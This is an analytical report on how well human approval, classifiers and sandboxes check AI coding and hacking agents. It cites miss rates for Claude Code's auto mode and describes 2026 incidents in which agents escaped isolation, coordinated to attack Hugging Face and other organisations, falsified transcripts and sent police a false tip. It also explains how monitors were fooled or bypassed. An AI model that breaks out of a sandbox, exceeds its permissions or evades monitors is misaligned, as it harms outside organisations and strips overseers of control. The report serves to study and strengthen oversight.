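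A reviewer can see what such a line does today, but its main effect may appear only after the company trains a new model. Claude might also write part of a monitor that will watch its successor. The company wants good code merged, so no rule forbids this. A system with a hidden aim would have a motive to exploit this, but an honest mistake could spread in the same way. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also concedes that people might be unable to build the tools needed to detect this.

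AI systems are starting to work on methods of supervision too. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

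Code that Claude writes still goes through two reviews before it is merged. An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws, and a person then decides whether to approve it. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), describes approval as "still a human call". After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. In one case, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

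Anthropic also tested the automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is an improvement, because the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs. But they were ordinary bugs, so the test is only weak evidence of whether the reviewer would catch flaws that a system had tried to hide.

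Human approval is under strain because there is much more code to review. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls human review a new bottleneck. If engineers had spent no more time on review than before, each line would have received an eighth as much attention. They may well spend more, since they write less code themselves. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for customers rather than an account of its own practice, describes teams that let Claude answer review comments and fix failed tests on its own changes until only the code owner's approval is missing. If Claude also reviewed the code, that approval would be the only judgement from outside the model. Thapa and colleagues warn about operators who all depend on one model, and their warning applies here because a model may miss the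 same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code that it made when writing it. A company could have people or another developer's model review any code that affects training or monitoring.

Even so, this route has clearer control points than the slow transfer of power across a society. A merge is a recorded action that a person can refuse or reverse. Reversing it does not repair a model already trained with the faulty code, but the company has further control points at the institutional level when it decides whether to start the training run, test the finished model and release it.

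Outsiders can only partly examine them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that the company's argument overlooks that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A review like this can expose a weak argument, but it depends on what the company discloses and cannot by itself stop a training run. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

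Researchers could test these control points directly by planting a flaw in the code or data for a small model. They would tell the reviewers, and later the people who test the finished model, that a flaw exists. If neither group could find it, neither the merge nor the release would be a control point for flaws of that kind.

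## Can people or classifiers recognise a harmful action before it runs?

Every proposal to check actions before they run assumes that the person or program checking them can usually tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Researchers can measure this ability with two rates. A check's *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both are needed to judge a check, because one that blocked every action would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

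Most of the published measurements concern coding agents, and many come from Anthropic, which sells one.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command each

The largest comparison between people and a classifier is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August. The company was justifying a change that, from 14 August, would have the auto mode classifier judge commands in new sessions on several of its plans, instead of asking the user to approve them.

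Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

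The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6 percent). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked.

People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some of the drop may come from differences between these testers, since those who approve everything quickly get through more prompts.

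The test may have underestimated people's ability to spot dangerous commands. The testers had no database of their own to lose, and a developer working on a live system might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should both have helped. Since these testers caught fewer than one in seven, ordinary users clicking through routine prompts seem unlikely to catch most dangerous commands.

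The classifier's 89 percent is harder to interpret, because Anthropic reports no false alarm rate from the same experiment. The setup may also have favoured the classifier, which compares commands with the user's instructions. A command swapped into a session probably has little to do with what the user requested, so it is easier to catch.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are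 a poor guide to the rate of harm in all sessions.

The post adds that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent Anthropic reported in March, and suggests that many people approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, an attentive user who rejected only the harmful prompts would still approve 99.99 percent.

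A better clue is that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people are willing to say no when asked about something they have an opinion on. They may just prefer another approach, though, so the rejections aren't evidence that they are good at spotting danger.

### Why the miss rates range from 6 to 81 percent

The false alarm rate of 0.4 percent comes from Anthropic's March tests of an earlier version of auto mode. In those tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

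The 17 percent figure represents only about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might apply the user's permission for one action to a similar action later. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

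The miss rate also depends on how cautious the designers make the check. When used alone, auto mode's quick first stage missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions and 1.8 percent of the synthetic ones, but it also blocks many more harmless actions than the full system does.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81 percent. This is the only independent test with a much worse result, and it used much harder cases.

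| Test set | Harmful actions | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands swapped into prompts, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests, April | 142 | 81% |

These figures can all be accurate, because "harmful" means something different in each row. Sending a company's passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user said. In the ambiguous cases, the action is often ordinary and only its target is wrong. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to "clear the printer's old invoices", and the agent pays an invoice from a different printer with a similar name. Someone who does not know which printer the manager meant could not tell this payment from a legitimate one.

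The classifier never receives tool results, so it may often be unable to determine who owns what the agent is about to change. A larger model would not solve this unless it also had access to the relevant records.

Ji and colleagues counted harmful edits inside the project folder as misses, although the classifier does not examine those edits. The classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the actions it did examine, so the exemption explains only some of the misses. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to a different kind of workload and do not see the two figures as contradictory. They tested only one agent model, on invented tasks, and nobody knows how common such ambiguous requests are in real work.

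Designers can improve a classifier by testing it. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen auto mode. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks, at least those of the same general kind.

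The August post also reports a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid hostile instructions in material the agents read, trying 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with permission checks turned off, so this result is weak evidence that the classifier works. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent check, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

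Simon Willison, a programmer who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote on his blog that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the rates from Anthropic's tests hold.

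| Who checks | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Classifier alone | 1.1 | About 400 |
| Both, and either can block | 0.95 | At least 400 |

The classifier would block about 409 actions, only 9 of them harmful. That seems tolerable if the agent only has to try again after a false alarm, but much less so if each block wakes an engineer. People might block even more harmless actions. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, which would mean blocking 3,000 of 100,000 actions, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger.

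The figure for using both checks comes from multiplying the two miss rates:

10 × 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the checks fail independently, but Anthropic's data suggest that their failures are not quite independent. The classifier missed 116 commands, of which the testers caught 6, or about 5 percent. If the errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Both missed the other 110, which raises the number of harmful actions in the example from 0.95 to 1.04. The difference is small and rests on a handful of cases, but it suggests that people are less likely to catch a harmful command if the classifier has missed it.

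Adding a person can even make things worse if they can overrule the classifier's blocks, because the only harmful actions that stay blocked are those that both would stop. In the experiment that was 137 of 1,053, so about 8.7 of the 10 harmful actions would run. Real users would probably do better than this, because a warning that the classifier has blocked something should make them more careful than an ordinary prompt would.

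Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If a harmful action gets through 11 percent of the time, and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

The attempts may not be independent, because a classifier that blocks a command will usually block the same command again. If its verdict never changed, ten attempts would have the same 11 percent chance of success as one. The real figure for a repeated request probably lies between 11 percent and the figure that assumes independence.

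Claude Code also limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 30 percent chance that one had already succeeded by then. The user would make the next decision, and the testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands. A user who knows about the three blocks should be more suspicious than the testers were, but no one has measured by how much.

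The other inputs are uncertain too. The rate of one harmful action in 10,000 is invented. The false alarm rate comes from the March version of the classifier and the miss rate from the August version, and they were measured on different test sets. On work as ambiguous as Ji and colleagues' cases, auto mode would miss about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and block nearly 20,000 harmless ones, given the 19.8 percent false alarm rate they found. The example also counts every harmful action equally, although deleting a customer database is much worse than deleting a draft. A company using such a calculation would have to measure the rates on its own agents' work and give more weight to actions it cannot undo.

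### Why approval becomes routine

The testers' poor results fit earlier research on warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers supervise coding agents, cites evidence that showing people a permission request does not ensure they understand it, and that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. The study also points out that reviewing the finished code is no substitute for approving actions, because an action's effects may never appear in the code.

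The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that fatigue is only part of the problem. Another cause is the automation bias that Thapa and colleagues described in operators of critical infrastructure. A third is *anchoring*, where people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. People also become complacent when a system usually works. An approval prompt makes all of these errors more likely because it presents the agent's choice first and asks only for agreement.

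Overseeing an agent is also hard because the user has to judge each step, remember the agent's plan and imagine what could go wrong while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A finance officer who has not processed an invoice for two years may no longer recognise a suspicious one.

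Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next version harder to supervise even if no developer intended it.

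Reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub seem to scrutinise AI agents' code less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent.

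Over the same months, reviewers in the same projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so general leniency does not explain the change. The agents' submissions also stayed about the same size. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, and the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved enough to justify more approvals and fewer comments. Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, compared with 97 percent for Claude Code's prompts. Reviewing finished work seems to hold people's attention better than approving one command after another, though the approval rates alone cannot prove this.

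*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupted their agents more often. They may have adapted by watching for signs of trouble instead of judging each step. This kind of oversight works only for actions that leave time to interrupt.

### Making approval more deliberate

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human approval, but they want developers to design for the limits of human attention and companies that use agents to organise work around those limits. They propose, among other things, asking people for approval less often. An agent could act without approval within fixed limits, automatic checks could handle whatever does not require judgement, and people could review a complete unit of work instead of every step.

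When a decision needs a person's approval, the system should make them think before they agree. In the invoice example, the finance officer might enter the amount they expect to pay before seeing the agent's figure. For a large payment, they might also have to write down what evidence would change their mind. The officer should not benefit from fast approvals, and should sometimes process invoices without the agent to stay in practice.

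The company should also measure whether the officer is still paying attention. One method is to plant known errors, called *canaries*, in the agent's work. If the officer approves a planted false invoice, the officer needs a break, a change of task or more training. The company could also track whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. Officers can also game these measures, for example by waiting before clicking if they know that the company times reviews.

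These proposals draw on research about earlier technology, and some are new. The paper does not test them on people supervising agents, and it notes early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to arguments that the problem will solve itself. They doubt that users will learn when to trust agents as they did with search engines, because people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a plan. They partly agree that better explanations will help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. They say that nobody has yet shown that systems can be aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary.

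Anthropic starts from a similar diagnosis and has a classifier make most of the decisions. Its evidence is stronger for obviously dangerous commands, where the classifier far outperformed the testers. The evidence is weakest for ambiguous actions, where the classifier did badly and nobody has tested people on the same cases. A person who knows which printer the manager meant might do better on these, provided they were still reading the prompts.

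### A study that would settle the question

None of these tests compares attentive people, habituated people and a classifier on the same realistic actions. To compare them, a study would randomly assign staff to one of four groups during several weeks of their ordinary work. One group would approve actions as Claude Code users did before auto mode. Another would use the slower prompts, planted errors and breaks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A third would rely on the classifier alone, and a fourth would need both the classifier and a person to allow an action before it ran.

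An independent evaluator would plant harmful-looking actions that could not run, much as Anthropic's vendor did. These actions would come from real incidents and range from obvious destruction to an ordinary action on the wrong target. They would have to be rare, because people who expect a planted action every hour will be more alert than people usually are at work. If 250 people in each group saw one such action a week for four weeks, each group would provide 1,000 cases, enough to measure a miss rate of 11 percent to within roughly two percentage points. The evaluator would count false alarms on the same work and record how much time each arrangement took.

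Part of this method already exists for automated checks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents. Most of them are tested on the same commands in the same harness, with only the approval step changed. Its test of auto mode used a GPT-5.6 model as the classifier, so the result does not measure the product Anthropic's customers use. An evaluator would have to test that product and repeat the test when the classifier changed.

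The most useful number would be the share of the classifier's misses that people catch, which was 6 out of 116 in Anthropic's experiment. If better-designed approval raised that share to half, companies would have good reason to require a second check by a person for actions they cannot undo. If it stayed near 5 percent even with rested, trained reviewers, staff would probably do more good by spending that time narrowing agents' permissions and practising how to reverse mistakes.

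## Do the checks hold when a capable system works against them?

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment contained nothing to help them get past the people and the classifier checking them. During 2026, however, AI agents tried to get past checks on real networks. Most were taking tests of hacking skill, so their developers had told them to break into something. Some agents reached organisations that had no part in the tests. Anthropic found no sign that its agents had goals beyond their tasks, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. These incidents therefore tested the checks less severely than an agent with a hidden aim would.

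### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be unusually persistent. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access, and fetched software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off its cyber classifiers and its automatic review of tool calls to measure what the models could do without them, but had left the isolation and security monitoring on.

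Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate through the package service, and on 8 July some exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

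Some limits held. The agents broke into one customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, but did not get into Modal's own platform through it. One agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credentials, but they let it read little beyond that server.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents used a different flaw to reach the internet within 47 hours of the rebuild.

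Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside the company's network. Staff stopped the evaluation and connected the two cases on 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI then shut down the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

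IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the missed warnings. The 27 June alert supports this. People noticed the problem 11 days before the agents reached the internet, but they made the wrong decision about it. Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the attack, since later runs carried it out, but a longer investigation might have revealed how the agents were cooperating.

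METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the company's response or its planned fixes, so the account of the alerts is OpenAI's own. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate record, so anyone relying on a monitor would want to know which record it reads.

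### An internet connection left open

The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to defeat any isolation. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products.

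The break-ins needed only basic techniques. In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model identified the company as real but carried on. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. PyPI's own security systems, which were independent of Anthropic, removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it, and Claude had used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

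In the remaining case, a research model stopped its attack on its own after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the record, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck rather than good judgement.

That later assessment, from September, also reported a fourth incident, from January, that the July review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

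### Forms, portals and live websites

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that these actions took place on the live internet. The tests appear to be the ones described in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), which names the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent offered code to an open-source project, and its volunteer maintainer rejected it. The institute's staff ended the runs within an hour of detecting the problem.

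Anthropic disclosed less severe cases on 9 October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that they included exploiting basic software flaws and submitting forms, some of them on government sites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

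The Australian government waited longer, learning on 10 September that an AI agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The agent was probably OpenAI's, since California's lawsuit against the company, filed on 16 November, cites incidents on Australian government websites.

The lawsuit also describes a more recent failure, on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the complaint, which no court has tested. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. In August, OpenAI had set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of an alert, and said staff should pause the activity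 if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the complaint is right, the response took about twice as long as the two steps allow.

In October, agents in an experiment by Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs had given about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of the case, Epoch noticed the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

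| Incident | Checks in place | Absent or failed | Held | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | Isolation, network limits, monitoring | Classifiers and action review off; isolation defeated; June alert did not stop the run | Modal's isolation; Hugging Face's detection | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Private code, data and credentials taken |
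| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic, 30 July) | Isolation, as Anthropic believed | Internet left open; classifiers and monitoring off; the organisations' own defences | PyPI's removal of the package | Anthropic, on 24 July, up to three months later | Data taken; malicious package run on 15 systems |
| False police tip, 18 July (Anthropic, 9 October) | Written instructions | No check on submitting forms | None known | Anthropic, in late September | A false lead in a homicide case |
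| Medicare portal, 18 June | Unclear | Prompt detection or notification | Unclear | Australian government learned on 10 September, 12 weeks later | Unclear |
| UK institute's 122 runs | Monitoring | Nothing stopped 19 unsanctioned actions beforehand | Maintainer's refusal; staff ended the runs | The institute, which acted within an hour of detection | Unwanted actions on live sites |
| Training run, 20 September (OpenAI, as alleged) | Sandbox, monitoring | Sandbox; no automatic stop | Detection | OpenAI, within minutes; the run lasted two more hours | Contact with an outside chatbot |
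| Epoch AI's website, October (Trajectory Labs) | Network limits, added during the experiment | Separation from the live site | Epoch's detection | Epoch | Tens of thousands of unwanted requests |

### An attack that nobody requested

The UK institute also compared how often two generations of models carried out an unrequested *supply-chain attack*, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. On 28 September it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were tested under the same conditions, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

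The newer model did this more than four times as often. But these figures count only agents that attempt the attack and succeed, so the increase could come from greater skill, greater willingness or both. The test also can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped Astra. And a model that suspects it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to a real company. Mythos 5 similarly insisted that the internet was fake.

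Newer models sometimes behave better, however. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to changes in training. But 30 percent is still far too high to leave such a model without external checks.

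### Growing capability or missing checks?

One explanation for the year's incidents is that agents are becoming too capable for the checks around them. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the agents defeated OpenAI's isolation while it was switched on, and did so again less than two days after engineers rebuilt the service. METR found that the agents cooperated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone. The agents in the Epoch experiment also got round a restriction soon after people imposed it.

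If this explanation is right, with each generation of models, well-configured checks will fail more often and repairs will stop working sooner. Independent checks will fail too, though perhaps later.

The checks may instead have failed because people had misconfigured them, switched them off or ignored them. All four of Anthropic's break-ins began with an open connection. The false police tip needed hardly any skill and came from a small model. OpenAI had turned off several of its safeguards, and its staff let the June run continue after an alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found several misconfigured sandboxes, but no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox built with the company's own tools.

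On this account, as long as ordinary safeguards are switched on, they should prevent most incidents, and a more capable model should make little difference. Both companies have evidence for this. OpenAI ran its automatic review on records of the July attack and found that the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also believes that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

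These results come from companies with an interest in showing that their products are safe, and most of the results rely on old records. Testing a check on recorded actions can establish whether it recognises them, but not how the agent would have responded if the check had blocked them. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent found another way.

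Checks by outside organisations are independent of the developer's mistakes, but they may still be weak, and their record is mixed. They did fairly well at detection: Hugging Face and Epoch both noticed activity on their systems. The volunteer maintainer and Modal's isolation each prevented something. But the defences of the organisations that Claude attacked failed against basic techniques, and PyPI needed an hour.

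Most of these incidents began with missing or misused checks, but the July attack went so far, and the repair did not last, because of the AI's capability. Weak checks and greater capability also make each other more dangerous, because capable agents that probe a system thousands of times are likely to find any mistake in its configuration. A newer model can break in through an open connection that an older model would never have used. OpenAI's report similarly warns that agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

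### When one mistake defeats several checks

How much protection a second check adds depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses a harmful action with probability *p*, and there is also a probability *c* that a single event disables both. Then the probability that the action gets past both is

c + (1 − c)p²

Suppose each of two checks has a 10 percent chance of failing (*p*). If they have no shared cause of failure, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance (*c*) of an event that defeats both, the total rises to about 6 percent. Adding a third check with the same weakness only reduces it to about 5.1 percent, while adding an equally fallible check that the shared event cannot affect reduces it to about 0.6 percent. A developer who already has several layers would therefore gain most from adding one that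 uses different equipment and is run by different people.

In the 2026 incidents, several causes each weakened more than one check. OpenAI's decision to measure its models without safeguards removed both the classifiers and the action review. The package service that supplied the agents' software also became their route to the internet and their way of communicating with each other, so weaknesses in that one service undermined the agents' separation from each other and from the outside world. One breach can also weaken later checks. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

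Checks can also fail together when agents share what they learn. In July, an agent that found a way through the isolation could tell hundreds of others, so a single failure affected all of them.

A check can also inherit the mistakes of the model it watches. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents after the fact.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
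| Auto mode's classifier | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought after a run | Caught two, but missed Mythos 5 |

The monitors that read Mythos 5's chain of thought failed to flag it because they accepted its reasoning that the internet was simulated and the harm was therefore not real. Auto mode's classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations, still missed one incident. Three incidents are too few to rank the monitors, but they show that a monitor that depends on a model's reasoning may fail exactly when that reasoning is wrong, even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

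OpenAI's report recommends multiple independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, so that agents have to defeat them all at the same time. Its planned sandboxes have two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. This would help if either layer had a flaw, but not if the same member of staff could switch off both for a test.

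### The incidents nobody noticed

The evidence covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Before July, neither Anthropic nor the organisations it was later able to contact knew about its break-ins, and Anthropic's first review missed one of the four break-ins. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, though neither that figure nor the complaint's total is a count of successful attacks.

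The way people searched for incidents probably favours the explanation based on missing checks. Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet, which works well for finding connections left open by mistake but less well for finding an agent that has defeated a check and hidden the evidence. If more capable agents are better at concealment, people are least likely to find the incidents that would best support the capability explanation.

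Tests are another source of bias. Developers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a collection of testing accidents will contain many cases of missing safeguards. Such a collection is much weaker evidence of how often checks fail in products, where they are normally on. Successful checks also leave few public reports, because blocked actions are rarely newsworthy.

Even when researchers know the number of runs, the rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but the institute counted a much wider range of actions, and its agents had different tasks and different internet access.

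Reporting may improve, since Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. But a company can only report what it has found, and the police in Philadelphia heard about the false tip only because Anthropic had discovered it.

### The same checks against weaker and stronger models

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the models and the checks independently. Evaluators would test perhaps three models of increasing capability on tasks that the models could not complete within the rules, because impossible tasks led to much of the July attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

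Each model would attempt the tasks with the safeguards off, with safeguards that share a network service and an underlying model, and with safeguards that run on separate systems under separate staff. All runs would take place on a closed network with imitation companies as targets. Some would use many agents that can communicate with each other, because checks that can contain a single agent may fail against a thousand.

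If harmful actions became more common with capability even when independent safeguards were on, that would support the view that safeguards become inadequate as systems grow more capable. If harmful actions became more common only when the safeguards were off, the remedy would mostly be to configure safeguards properly and keep them on. If the increase occurred only when safeguards shared components, that would show that developers should focus on making safeguards independent.

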